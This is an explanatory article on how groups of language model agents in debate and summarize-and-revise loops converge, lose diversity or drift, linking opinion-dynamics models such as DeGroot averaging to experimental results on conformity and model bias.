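# How iterated summarize-and-revise loops among language model agents converge or collapse

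## How a summarize-and-revise loop works, and what counts as convergence or collapse

In a summarize-and-revise loop, several language model agents answer a question, receive one another's answers or a summary of them, revise, and repeat. Each agent is a running copy of a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, with its own instructions and record of what it has read. Developers use these loops to get better answers than a single copy gives. They also use groups of agents as checks on one another, or as stand-ins for a varied public. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) points out that these last two uses assume the agents keep distinct views while they interact.

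Researchers in opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how members of a group influence one another, have modeled this kind of process since the 1970s. Their models treat an opinion as a number and influence as an update rule, a function that calculates each member's next opinion from their own and the ones they hear. Anyone who knows the rule can work out whether the group's opinions settle, how fast, and at what values. A language model takes in and puts out text by no known rule of this kind, so researchers have to infer one from its behavior.

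### Three designs

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that many later experiments start from. Each agent first answers alone. A program then pastes the other agents' full answers into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer. All agents revise at once, so every reply responds to the previous round's answers. This repeats for as many rounds as the experimenters choose.

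The main debate experiments ran three copies of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for two rounds. Debate raised accuracy from 67% for a single agent to 82% on arithmetic problems, and from 77% to 85% on grade-school word problems. A majority vote among several agents without debate scored 69% on arithmetic and 81% on word problems. With only a hundred problems per task, debate's four-point lead over voting on word problems is within the reported error margins, but its arithmetic lead is well outside them. The protocol is still in use, although the model is long out of date.

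One round has a compact form, which Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, spell out:

y_i(t) = D(q; y_j(t−1) for every j in N(i))

Here q is the question, y_i(t) is agent i's answer after t revisions, and y_i(0) is its first answer. N(i) is the set of agents whose answers agent i sees, including its own, and D is one call to the model. D is random because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If every N(i) contains all the agents, each agent reads every other agent's answer; smaller sets give a sparse network.

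If ten agents each read the other nine answers, they make ninety readings per round. The shared-summary design reduces this to twenty by adding an aggregator, an agent that turns several answers into one text. In each round the aggregator reads all ten answers and writes a summary, which every agent reads before revising its own answer. Du and colleagues needed something similar for groups of five or more, because the agents' answers, pasted together, no longer fit into the model's input. They had ChatGPT condense the other agents' answers first, and debate then worked better than it had with the pasted answers.

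The designer decides what the summary should contain, and instructions vary considerably. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) borrows from the Delphi method, which polls experts in rounds with anonymous feedback between them. Its moderator must report how many participants raised each point, the reasons on each side, rarely held views and open uncertainties, and must not call the majority correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, instead tell the aggregator to weigh the answers critically and merge them into a single reply. Merging may settle a disagreement before any agent has revised its answer, whereas the Delphi summary keeps disagreements visible. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025), the model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a summary of limited length, and writes the next drafts from that summary.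 Each summary draws only on the latest drafts, so an idea that drops out of them returns only if a later draft reinvents it.

In the remaining design, a single model repeatedly receives its own latest text with the same request to improve it. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* also tests a version in which the model lists the flaws in its answer before each rewrite. The model sees no text from other agents, so any change comes from the model, the prompt and chance.

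Groups also need a way to reach a final answer. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compares three: the agents vote, they keep talking until they agree, or a designated judge picks the answer.

### One question, two rounds

A puzzle from Du and colleagues shows how the shared-summary design works. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The task is to find the total number of gems, which is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595.

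Suppose three agents, A, B and C, first answer 595, 560 and 560. B and C both subtracted 35 a second time when counting the emeralds, a mistake one agent made in the original experiment. The aggregator writes that two agents got 560 and one got 595, and that they disagree on whether there are 245 or 280 emeralds. Each agent then reads this summary and its own earlier work. B rereads the puzzle, finds its mistake and changes its answer to 595, while A and C keep their answers.

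The aggregator now writes a new summary, stating that two agents answer 595, one answers 560, and the point of dispute is the same. C reads it and switches to 595, so the group agrees after two rounds.

The group could easily have settled on the wrong answer instead. If A had read "two agents got 560" and switched to that answer, all the agents would have agreed after one round and the discussion would have looked successful.

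### Turning an answer into a number

To apply the mathematics, researchers write agent i's opinion after t revisions as a number x_i(t) between 0 and 1. For the gem puzzle, let x be 1 if the agent answers 595 and 0 otherwise. The group's mean then goes from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1. The number represents support for an answer rather than the answer itself, since averaging 560 and 595 would give 577.5 gems, which no agent proposed. When a question has several possible answers, the opinion becomes a list of probabilities that sum to 1. On a contested question such as immigration policy, 0 can mean fully against and 1 fully for.

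The easiest way to get x is to take the agent's stated answer. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) has agents give their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) asks them for a ranked list of five diagnoses with a probability for each. But a stated probability can be a poor guide to how settled the model is. Du and colleagues found that agents, when asked how sure they were, reported high confidence even in answers that contradicted one another.

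If the agents write free text, a scorer can rate it. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had a separate model grade each message from −3 to 3, then rescaled the grades to between 0 and 1. Fadel and colleagues used a scorer with seven labels, from strongly against to strongly for, and compared it with one human reader on 1,473 texts. The two chose the same label 62% of the time and were within one step of each other 93% of the time. When the scorer erred, it mostly picked the more extreme label, which could exaggerate the study's finding that groups end at the extremes. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, instead convert each post into a vector that represents its stance and compute how much closer it is to a reference text in favor than to one against.

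The third reading uses token probabilities. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, asks for a two-digit number that expresses belief in a claim and, instead of letting the model pick one, averages over all hundred possibilities:

x_i = (1/99) × Σ (10·d₁ + d₂) × p(d₁) × p(d₂ given d₁)

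The sum runs over both digits, d₁ and d₂, from 0 to 9. Repeated measurements agree to within 0.005, varying far less than sampled answers do. But the method needs access to the model's probabilities. Also, because x is an average, it is the same for a model that puts half its probability on 20 and half on 80 as for one that puts all of it on 50.

Some studies use more than one measure. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) records both the labels that agents choose and the first-token probabilities behind them. The choice of measure can affect the conclusion. Using their scorer's ratings, Fadel and colleagues found that groups in which every agent read every other agent ended with less variety than groups on a sparser network (p = 0.022). The difference was not significant when they used the agents' own declared labels (p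 = 0.11).

### Four outcomes that look alike

"The agents converged" can mean at least four things.

Convergence can mean that the texts stop changing. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each. They count a text as roughly settled when, for two revisions in a row, the edits amount to less than 2% of its characters and its length in words changes by less than 3%. Every abstract met this test. With randomness switched off, every abstract also reached a version that the model returned unaltered, after 2.6 revisions on average. At the default setting, 94% reached such a version at some point, but only 56% went through the final revision unchanged, so a text that has stopped changing can start again. These figures don't measure quality, so Wu and colleagues had a different model judge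 ten of the abstracts. It preferred the final version every time, but the task was to polish prose without changing its content, and a stable answer to a problem could still be wrong.

A loop can also converge in this sense without the agents agreeing. Yang set up two communities with opposed opinions and told the agents to favor information that confirmed their views. The gap between the communities stayed at 102% to 109% of its original size. Without that instruction, it shrank to about half its original size or less.

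Agreement, or consensus, means that all agents hold the same opinion, but researchers differ in how strictly they apply this. Fadel and colleagues require a variance of exactly zero, and 21 of their 108 group discussions met that standard. In another 32, every agent that took a side took the same one, but some agents were neutral or opinions differed in strength. Yazici and colleagues call it consensus when the standard deviation of opinions has fallen to about 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

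Agents can converge on a wrong answer. Du and colleagues reported that debates typically ended in a single answer, which the agents confidently affirmed even though it was sometimes wrong. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 960 cases in which an agent kept its answer when asked again alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing what the peers had chosen. In 349 cases the agent went from wrong to right, in 295 from right to wrong, and in 316 from one wrong answer to another. Counting only switches toward peers would not distinguish these outcomes.

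The last outcome is a loss of variety. For opinions on a scale, this is usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean. In the gem puzzle, the variance starts at 0.22, is unchanged after the first round even though the share of correct agents doubles, and is zero at the end.

For longer texts, measured variety depends on whether one counts wordings or meanings. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that two interventions, one of which removed the agents' memory, made the wording of a group's output more varied but did not widen its range of meanings. Measured variety also depends on whether one looks at a single run or many. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that ideas can spread out during one session while the pool of ideas from all sessions narrows.

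A loss of variety counts as collapse only if the answers bunch together for reasons unrelated to their correctness. In the version of the example that ends well, B and C gave up 560 because B found an error and C accepted the correction, so the loss of variety was an improvement. If A had given in to the majority instead, that would have been collapse, although the variance would also have fallen to zero. Fadel and colleagues avoid this problem by using only contested questions with no correct answer, so a shrinking spread can't be mistaken for progress toward the truth.

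### Two comparisons

A claim that discussion helped or hurt needs a baseline. The majority vote baseline is the most common answer among the agents' independent first answers, which amounts to a debate with zero rounds. Choi and colleagues found that majority voting accounts for most of the gain usually credited to debate. In the gem puzzle, the majority vote is 560, so the loop did beat the baseline.

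But B might have found the mistake on a second look, without reading a summary. The solo control tests for this by having the same agents revise for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's texts. Fadel and colleagues ran 25 agents, all copies of one small open model, with assigned opening opinions on topics such as abortion and climate policy, and started the solo and group runs from identical first texts. When the agents worked alone, the variance in their opinions fell by 44% on average, nearly all of it at the first revision. It fell by 86% in groups where every agent read all the others. Peers did narrow the range of opinion, but an experimenter without the solo run would have attributed the whole drop to them.

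Hao and colleagues ran both comparisons and found that either one alone can mislead. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions, and wherever they disagreed they answered again, either alone or after reading their peers' reasoning. A vote on the first answers was right 76.2% of the time. A vote on the revised answers was right 77.4% of the time in both conditions, so discussion improved the vote no more than reconsidering alone did. On the disputed questions, individual agents were right more often after reading their peers' reasoning (45.9%) than after reconsidering alone (42.2%), but the extra correct answers did not improve the group's decision.

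The solo prompt has to match the group prompt closely. In a side test by Hao and colleagues, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told simply to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The rate varies even more between models. On the main set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without peers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%, so we can learn little about one model from a control run on another.

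### Five views of what the loops do

Explanations of how these loops behave fall into five views: agents average one another's opinions, loops drift to what the model already favors, discussion leaves expected accuracy unchanged, repeated revision corrects errors, and groups lock in early errors. The views group results by claim, so one author may support several. They conflict only in part, because some concern how fast a group settles, some where it ends up, and some whether its final answer is right. Yazici and colleagues, for instance, found results that fit two of the views. Disagreement among their agents halved about as quickly as averaging predicts, but the opinion the group settled on depended heavily on the topic and hardly at all on where the agents had started, which fits drift.

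## The view that agents average one another's opinions

The simplest of the five views treats revision as averaging. In each round, an agent moves to a weighted mean of its own opinion and the ones it has just read. The claim is that the agent's opinions, measured from outside, move as if it were averaging, not that the language model actually calculates a mean. If that is right, a few numbers per agent are enough to predict whether a group will agree, how fast, and on what.

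### Fixed weights

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard averaging model in 1974, in *Reaching a Consensus*. Agent i's next opinion is

x_i(t+1) = w_i1·x_1(t) + w_i2·x_2(t) + … + w_in·x_n(t)

where w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. No weight is negative, each agent's weights sum to 1, and they stay the same from round to round. If W is the table of all the weights, with one row per agent, the whole group follows x(t+1) = W x(t), and after t rounds x(t) = Wᵗ x(0). As *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) explains, DeGroot's contribution was to take known results about Markov chains, random processes in which the next step depends only on the present state, and apply them to groups of people.

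These results give an exact condition for consensus, which *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) states in terms of shared sources. A group reaches consensus from any opening opinions if and only if, after enough rounds, every two agents both draw on some common agent, who may be one of the two. In the table Wᵗ, this means any two rows have a positive entry in the same column. The condition can fail in two ways. If four agents form two pairs and each pair listens only to itself, each pair settles on its own opinion. If two agents both drop their own answer and copy the other's, they swap opinions forever.

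When the group does agree, it settles on a weighted mean of the opening opinions. To see why, take a set of influence weights c_1 to c_n that sum to 1 and satisfy cW = c. The weighted mean of the group's opinions, c·x, then never changes, because

c·x(t+1) = cW x(t) = c·x(t).

At the end all agents hold the same opinion, so that opinion is the weighted mean and must equal c·x(0), the weighted mean at the start. The equation cW = c also shows that each agent's influence is the sum of the weights that others give it, each multiplied by the influence of the agent giving it. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) describes this in network terms, with an agent being influential when influential agents give it weight.

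The speed of convergence depends on the eigenvalues of W. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some pattern of opinions v satisfies Wv = λv, so each round multiplies that pattern by λ. Complete agreement has λ = 1, because averaging identical opinions changes nothing. Disagreement is usually a mix of other patterns, whose eigenvalues are all smaller than 1 in size when the consensus condition holds. The pattern with the largest of these, the second-largest eigenvalue of W, fades most slowly. If that eigenvalue is 0.5, the disagreement eventually halves every round, while at 0.9 halving takes between six and seven rounds.

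### An example with three agents

Suppose agent 1 reads agents 2 and 3, and they read only agent 1. The rows of weights for agents 1, 2 and 3 are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6), and their initial opinions are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.560 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.464 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.387 | 0.426 | 0.038 |

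The group settles at 0.4, although the mean of the opening opinions is 0.6 and two of the three agents started at 0.8. Agent 1, which started at 0.2, has an influence weight of 2/3, and the other two have 1/6 each. These weights satisfy cW = c, since 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.4 = 2/3 for agent 1, and similarly for the others. The consensus is 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Agent 1 has this much influence because it is slow to move. It gives away only 0.2 of its weight each round, while the others give away 0.4. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, derive the general formula for a star, a network in which one central agent exchanges messages with all the rest. If the central agent keeps weight h on itself and the others each keep s, its share of the final opinion is

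(1 − s) / ((1 − s) + (1 − h)).

With these weights, the central agent counts for 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. It would count for the same share in a group of thirty, because the formula does not include the number of other agents. An aggregator that writes a shared summary has a similar position.

The eigenvalues of this W are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, but the gap in the table shrinks by a factor of 0.4 each round. The 0.6 is the rate for disagreement between agents 2 and 3, which doesn't appear in the example because they start at the same value. If they had started at 0.7 and 0.9, the group would still settle at 0.4, but the difference between the two would shrink only by a factor of 0.6 each round and would outlast the other differences. Two agents who never read each other are slow to agree, even when both read the same third agent.

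### Anchors, and disagreement that lasts

When agents repeatedly average one another's opinions, almost any connected group ends up unanimous. This is awkward for anyone who studies people, because real communities often stay divided. Hegselmann and Krause quote Robert Abelson, who wondered in 1964 what a model would have to assume to produce such lasting division.

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen gave one answer. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, assume that whatever shaped a person's first opinion keeps acting on them in every later round. In the version that most later authors use, each agent has a stubbornness g_i between 0 and 1, the weight it keeps on its own opening opinion:

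x_i(t+1) = g_i·x_i(0) + (1 − g_i)·[w_i1·x_1(t) + … + w_in·x_n(t)]

When every g_i is 0, this is DeGroot's model again. For a language model agent, the anchor might be its instructions, a bias from training, or its own first answer, which is often still in the prompt.

Disagreement can now last indefinitely. Suppose the group has settled with every agent at the same opinion a. The formula then gives a = g_i·x_i(0) + (1 − g_i)·a, which holds for an agent with any stubbornness only if a = x_i(0). So the group can reach consensus only if all its stubborn agents started with the same opinion.

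In the three-agent example, a stubbornness of 0.5 for everyone leaves agent 1 at 0.275 and the others at 0.65. A stubbornness of 0.1 still keeps them apart, at about 0.37 and 0.46. Hegselmann and Krause repeat a four-person example from Friedkin and Johnsen's later work in which opening opinions of 25, 25, 75 and 85 settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The third person in that group listens to nobody, so without the anchors everyone would have ended at 75.

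The final opinions are still weighted means of the opening ones, but each agent now has its own set of weights. Sociologists had separate theories for conformity and for lasting conflict, but Friedkin and Johnsen used this result to argue that one process of influence produces both. Which one occurs depends on how far apart people's opinions start and how influence is distributed among them.

Disagreement can also survive without anchors if agents listen less over time. Hegselmann and Krause take two agents, one of whom never moves. If the other agent gives the fixed one a weight of 1/t in round t, starting from round 2, the two still agree in the end. If the weight falls as 1/t², the gap shrinks only to half its original size. The moving agent listens less and less in both cases, so an observer who saw only a few rounds might not be able to tell them apart.

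### Ignoring distant opinions

In the models so far, the weights do not depend on what anyone thinks. Hegselmann and Krause study a rule in which they do. An agent listens only to opinions within a distance ε of its own, counting itself, and moves to their plain average:

x_i(t+1) = the mean of all x_j(t) with |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

This is the bounded-confidence model. In the three-agent example, if all the agents can read each other and ε is 0.5, agent 1 is out of range of the other two and no agent ever changes its opinion. If ε is 0.7, they all move to 0.6 in one round.

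Once a gap wider than ε opens between two neighboring opinions, it never closes, because agents on each side average only opinions from their own side. Agents within each final cluster reach exact agreement after a finite number of rounds, whereas averaging with fixed weights usually only approaches agreement.

Gaps can open between agents even when each starts within ε of a neighbor. For example, with ε at 0.2, six agents might start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The two at the ends have neighbors on only one side, so they move inward. Opinions cluster near the ends, and averaging with these clusters moves the middle agents outward. By the fifth round the two middle agents are more than 0.2 apart, and one round later the agents form two groups, at about 0.33 and 0.67. Five agents spaced exactly ε apart do reach consensus, as Hegselmann and Krause point out, so group size alone can affect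 the outcome.

They simulated larger groups, starting with 625 random opinions. At ε = 0.01, 38 separate opinions remained. At 0.15 there were two camps, and at 0.25 everyone agreed. Each run settled in fewer than 15 rounds. They then repeated the simulation 50 times at each of 40 values of ε and found the same progression from many opinions to two camps to one as ε increased.

### The opening range

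None of the three models can take an opinion outside the opening range, the span between the lowest and highest opening opinion. The proof takes two lines:

1. If every current opinion lies between the lowest opening opinion L and the highest opening opinion H, every next opinion does too, because it is a weighted mean of numbers between L and H, with no negative weights.
2. The opening opinions lie between L and H, so by repeating step 1, the opinions in every later round do as well.

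When an opinion is a list of probabilities, the same argument confines the group to mixtures of the opening lists.

Under this view, discussion can spread a correct answer that at least one agent already has or leans toward, but it cannot produce one that nobody had considered. If all three agents in the gem puzzle had answered 560, each would have had an opinion of 0 about the correct answer, 595, and averaging would have kept those opinions at 0. The averaging rule does not allow for an agent finding the mistake on rereading.

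The view is testable because averaging, with any weights, keeps a group within the range of its opening opinions. A group that clearly leaves that range is therefore not averaging. Pokharel and Dantu report that groups built on some model families do leave it. Groups that stay inside can still be tested by how closely they follow the predicted path.

### How well the models fit

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, used conditions that suit averaging about as well as any could. Five copies of one model discussed what kind of person "Noah" is, an invented character about whom the model had little reason to prefer one opinion to another. Each copy opened with a different stance, from strongly negative to strongly positive, then read the others' short posts and wrote a new one in each of the remaining rounds, 20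 in all. The researchers scored every post with a program that rates the sentiment of tweets, and looked for the averaging weights that best reproduced the scores across all rounds. They repeated this with five models in total, and ran another discussion with each in which the agents' opening posts stayed in their prompts, to imitate anchoring.

DeepSeek V3 followed the averaging model almost perfectly, with a total fitting error of 0.009 over the whole discussion. Qwen2.5 came next at 0.11. Mistral Large fit worst, at 1.10, and He and colleagues suspect that it combines opinions by some other rule. In the anchored runs, where agents could still see their opening posts, average stubbornness ranged from 0.02 for Mistral Large to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini, so agents on average gave more than four fifths of the weight to the current discussion.

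So at least some models' opinions change much as averaging predicts when nothing else influences them. But the prompt told agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average. The error figures also don't account for how far opinions moved, so a group that settles early and then repeats itself gets a low error. The fit was worse in the anchored runs for all five models, but those runs were separate discussions with a different prompt, so the difference is weak evidence about which model of influence is better.

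The fitted weights are less trustworthy than the fit. He and colleagues also ran mixed groups, with one agent from each of the five models. In the averaging run, the best-fitting weights for DeepSeek V3 were 0 on its own last opinion, 0.76 on Qwen2.5's and 0.24 on Mistral Large's. In the anchored run, they were 0.34 on its own, 0 on Qwen2.5's and 0.66 on Mistral Large's. The extra text in the prompt may have changed which agents influenced DeepSeek V3, or quite different weights may reproduce similar paths. Either way, one can't read a table of such weights as a record of which models influence which. He and colleagues also caution that other opening stances might give other patterns.

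Abedini and colleagues tested the anchored model on a harder task, with questions that have correct answers. They used 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and 100 in which agents had to choose the right software tool for a request. They tested six language models in groups of four, six or eight agents, connected either all to all or through a central agent. At the start and after each of ten rounds, every agent reported a probability for each option. The researchers later fitted the anchored model's equation to these reports, and the agents never saw it.

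R², the share of the variation in the data that the equation accounts for (1 is a perfect fit), ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 over the ten rounds, depending on the language model and the set of questions. Since a flexible formula can fit almost any path after the fact, Abedini and colleagues also fitted the weights using only the reports up to round 7, then used the equation to predict rounds 8 to 10. R² then ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B were the most predictable, at 0.96 to 0.97, and a small Mistral model was the least predictable.

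This is the best evidence that averaging with anchors can predict later rounds of a discussion as well as describe a finished one. The result is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Abedini and colleagues note that opinions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds. By round 8 there is often little left to predict, and a forecast that repeated round 7 might also do well. Updating the weights after each new round improved the predictions for every model, which suggests that the weights change during the discussion, though the equation treats them as fixed.

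Each group contained one agent instructed to defend a wrong answer throughout, and the researchers used prompts to vary how readily the others changed their minds. The anchored model describes agents that stick to their original answer best, so we can't infer from its high scores how well it would describe a group of ordinary agents who are all trying to get the answer right.

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of that missing case. Each group had five copies of the same model, either GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen2.5 models, and all the agents read one another's responses for five rounds. The agents had roles or writing styles in some runs and no special instructions in others. The anchored model again fitted closely, including for the groups without special instructions. Its mean squared error was about 0.002, so it typically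 missed a reported probability by four or five percentage points.

But Bause and colleagues fitted the equation to each question separately, which leaves it a lot of freedom. With five agents, it has 25 adjustable numbers. Five rounds of reports on a question with five options supply only about 100 numbers to fit, and many barely change between rounds. A close fit means that some set of weights reproduces the discussion, but those weights may not have been predictable beforehand.

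### Weights that change with the question

Bause and colleagues found that the fitted weights varied widely across questions. An agent that dominated one discussion could have little influence in the next. They argue that this variation is what makes discussion useful, although it looks like a failure for DeGroot's model, which assumes fixed weights.

Under the anchored model, a group's final opinion on question q is a weighted mean of its members' opening opinions:

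final opinion = π_1(q)·x_1(0) + … + π_n(q)·x_n(0)

If the weights π were the same for every question, discussion would amount to a weighted vote, which a program could calculate from the first answers using a fraction of the compute. If the weights change with the question, the group resembles a mixture of experts, a machine learning design in which a trained component called the router sets how much each specialist counts for each input. In the group, the agents' discussion sets the weights instead of a trained router.

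Whether this helps depends on where the weight goes. Bause and colleagues measure error by the squared distance between the group's probabilities and the truth, which allows an exact breakdown:

group's error = weighted mean of the agents' errors − weighted spread of their opinions

A group can do well by giving more weight to accurate agents or by mixing different opinions, since errors in different directions partly cancel. These aims conflict, because putting all the weight on one agent leaves no spread of opinions. Discussion beats a fixed set of weights only when the group gains more by shifting weight toward the agents who are right about the question at hand than it loses from the reduced spread. To beat its best single agent, the group needs members who are good at different questions, and it must not give too much weight to the wrong agents for each question.

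The case for discussion is clearest when most agents share a mistake. Suppose one of five agents gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and each of the four other options 0.025. The remaining agents each give the correct answer 0.1, one particular wrong answer 0.6, and the other three options 0.1 each. A plain average gives the correct answer 0.26 and that wrong answer about 0.49, so the group chooses the wrong answer. If the agents instead follow the most confident agent, they choose the correct one. But if the most confident agent is wrong and the other four are right, following it makes all five wrong.

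In the experiments, confident agents did have more influence. Bause and colleagues measured confidence by how concentrated an agent's opening probabilities were. They then trained a classifier on the agents' prompts, confidence, accuracy and agreement with the group, and it identified the most influential agent about 90% of the time. Confidence relative to the rest of the group was among the strongest predictors. Confident agents were also right more often, so some of the influence went to accurate agents, but accuracy itself was more weakly linked to influence.

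Bause and colleagues also found that the most stubborn agents were the most influential. This is partly because the formula for the final weights multiplies each agent's share by its own stubbornness, so an agent with zero stubbornness has no influence by definition, however persuasive its arguments were. The groups also nearly always reached consensus, which they call unexpected under the anchored model. Consensus would make sense if most agents had almost no stubbornness, or if only one had much of it, but then small errors in the fitted stubbornness could change the influence weights a great deal. They excluded about 4% of the successful fits from this part of the analysis because the weights were too unstable.

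Comparing the accuracy of discussion with that of fixed weights tests the argument more directly. Bause and colleagues compared discussion with a plain average of the opening probabilities and with a single set of weights tuned to perform as well as possible across all the questions. They used three models and four kinds of prompt, giving 12 comparisons per set of questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, discussion was more accurate than both alternatives in 11 of the 12. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 80.4% with the plain average, 82.0% with tuned weights and 82.6% after discussion. Discussion was more accurate than both alternatives in only five of the 12 comparisons on BBQ, which tests for social bias, and in one of the 12 on the everyday-knowledge questions.

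This pattern fits the view that the weighting sometimes gives more influence to the agent that is right, and that this helps more on hard questions. But most of the leads are small, and many are within the margins of error. Neither alternative has a single agent revise its answer alone, so some of the gain on MMLU-Pro may have come from agents reconsidering their answers.

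## The view that loops drift to what the model already favors

In the averaging models, a group's final opinion depends on where its members start. The second view is that the language model itself determines the final opinion. Training leaves a model with leanings on many topics, and copies of the same model share them. If each agent moves a little toward the favored opinion whenever it revises, the group's mean moves the same way, and the starting opinions matter less with every round. Drift is this systematic movement of the mean in one direction.

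Yazici and colleagues ran 150 discussions about bitcoin and veganism, each starting with a large majority on one side. Groups that began against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favor could change sides. On veganism, groups leaned toward approval. Averaging opinions would not explain why the two topics differ.

Dhayalkar formalizes the idea, arguing that a small bias in each exchange is enough to move a group to an extreme, and tests the argument on eight small open models.

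### Three assumptions of classical consensus theory

Dhayalkar's argument starts from three assumptions that the classical theory makes:

1. An agent's next opinion lies within the range of the opinions it can see, including its own.
2. The group's mean opinion stays the same from round to round.
3. The weight an agent gives to a message depends on who sent it, and not on the opinion in it or the wording.

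The first assumption keeps a group inside its opening range and prevents the gap between the most extreme opinions from growing. If agents can overshoot the visible range by up to δ, the gap can grow by 2δ in one round, because one agent may overshoot at the top and another at the bottom. A connected network then no longer guarantees agreement.

The second assumption is stricter than DeGroot's model, which conserves only the mean weighted by influence. In the three-agent example, the plain mean fell from 0.6 to 0.4 even though every agent followed the averaging rule. The plain mean stays fixed only if every agent receives as much weight as it gives. It is reasonable to expect this of identical copies of one model that read each other, which is the case Dhayalkar tests.

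The third assumption lets a designer predict a group's behavior from a diagram of who reads whom. If wording changes the weights, two groups with the same diagram and the same opening opinions can end up with different opinions.

### The realized weight

To test the assumptions, Dhayalkar measures how far an agent moves toward a peer. If an agent with opinion x_i reads a peer's opinion x_j and moves to x_i′, its realized weight is

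r = (x_i′ − x_i) / (x_j − x_i)

The ratio r is the fraction of the gap between an agent and its peer that the agent closes. Suppose an agent at 0.5 reads a peer at 0.8. If it moves to 0.59, it has closed 0.09 of a gap of 0.3, so r is 0.3. If it jumps past the peer to 0.9, r is 1.33, and if it backs away to 0.44, r is −0.2.

Averaging allows only values of r from 0 to 1. An agent averaging two opinions moves to (1 − w)·x_i + w·x_j, so w equals r. A negative r would therefore need a negative weight, which DeGroot's model forbids. The bounded-confidence model doesn't allow a negative r either, because it changes only which opinions an agent averages.

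### How a small bias adds up

Now suppose that each round shifts the group's mean opinion m by the same small amount b:

m(t+1) = m(t) + b

After T rounds the mean is m(0) + T·b, unless it has already reached the end of the scale. With b = 0.02, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.3 + 30 × 0.02 = 0.9 after 30 rounds and 1 after 35. A group that starts at 0.7 also reaches 1, but after 15 rounds, so the starting point affects only how many rounds it takes to get there.

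If b is positive, the group becomes certain of even a false claim, however skeptical it was at first. Testing agents one exchange at a time might not reveal the problem, because a shift of two percentage points would be easy to overlook.

### What Dhayalkar measured

The first of Dhayalkar's three experiments measured single exchanges. Each model received a chat history in which it seemed to have already stated its confidence in a claim, then read a peer's figure and gave an updated one. The claims were 15 facts, 15 popular myths, such as the goldfish's three-second memory, and 15 open questions. Dhayalkar tested every combination of seven starting opinions for the model, seven opinions for the peer and four wordings of the message. Together with runs in which the model simply reconsidered its own answer, this gave 73,080 measurements across the eight models.

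The second experiment ran 640 groups of 12 real agents, each on a network for eight rounds. The third simulated 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Running the real models at that scale would have been far too expensive, so Dhayalkar turned each model's measured exchanges into a formula, filling in the values between the measured opinions, and used it to update the agents. Both experiments used the same four claims, two of them myths: that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and that humans use only 10% of their brains.

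| Model | Updates outside the visible range | Mean drift per exchange, true claims | Mean drift per exchange, false claims | Most simulated groups on the false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | +0.229 | +0.248 | believe |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | +0.100 | +0.096 | believe |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22% | +0.003 | −0.070 | reject |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | +0.069 | −0.025 | believe |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34% | +0.102 | −0.015 | believe |
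| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | +0.107 | −0.040 | reject |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | +0.187 | −0.088 | reject |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | +0.050 | −0.084 | reject |

(The number before the B gives the model's size in billions of parameters.)

Every model often moved outside the range between its own opinion and its peer's. The percentages overstate how much of this is a reaction to the peer. In one seventh of the exchanges, the peer held exactly the agent's own opinion, so almost any movement counted as leaving the range. Models also change their figures when asked to reconsider without a peer's message. If we count only the exits that went against this solo movement, 38% remain for the smallest model and between 4% and 13% for the others, whereas averaging would produce none.

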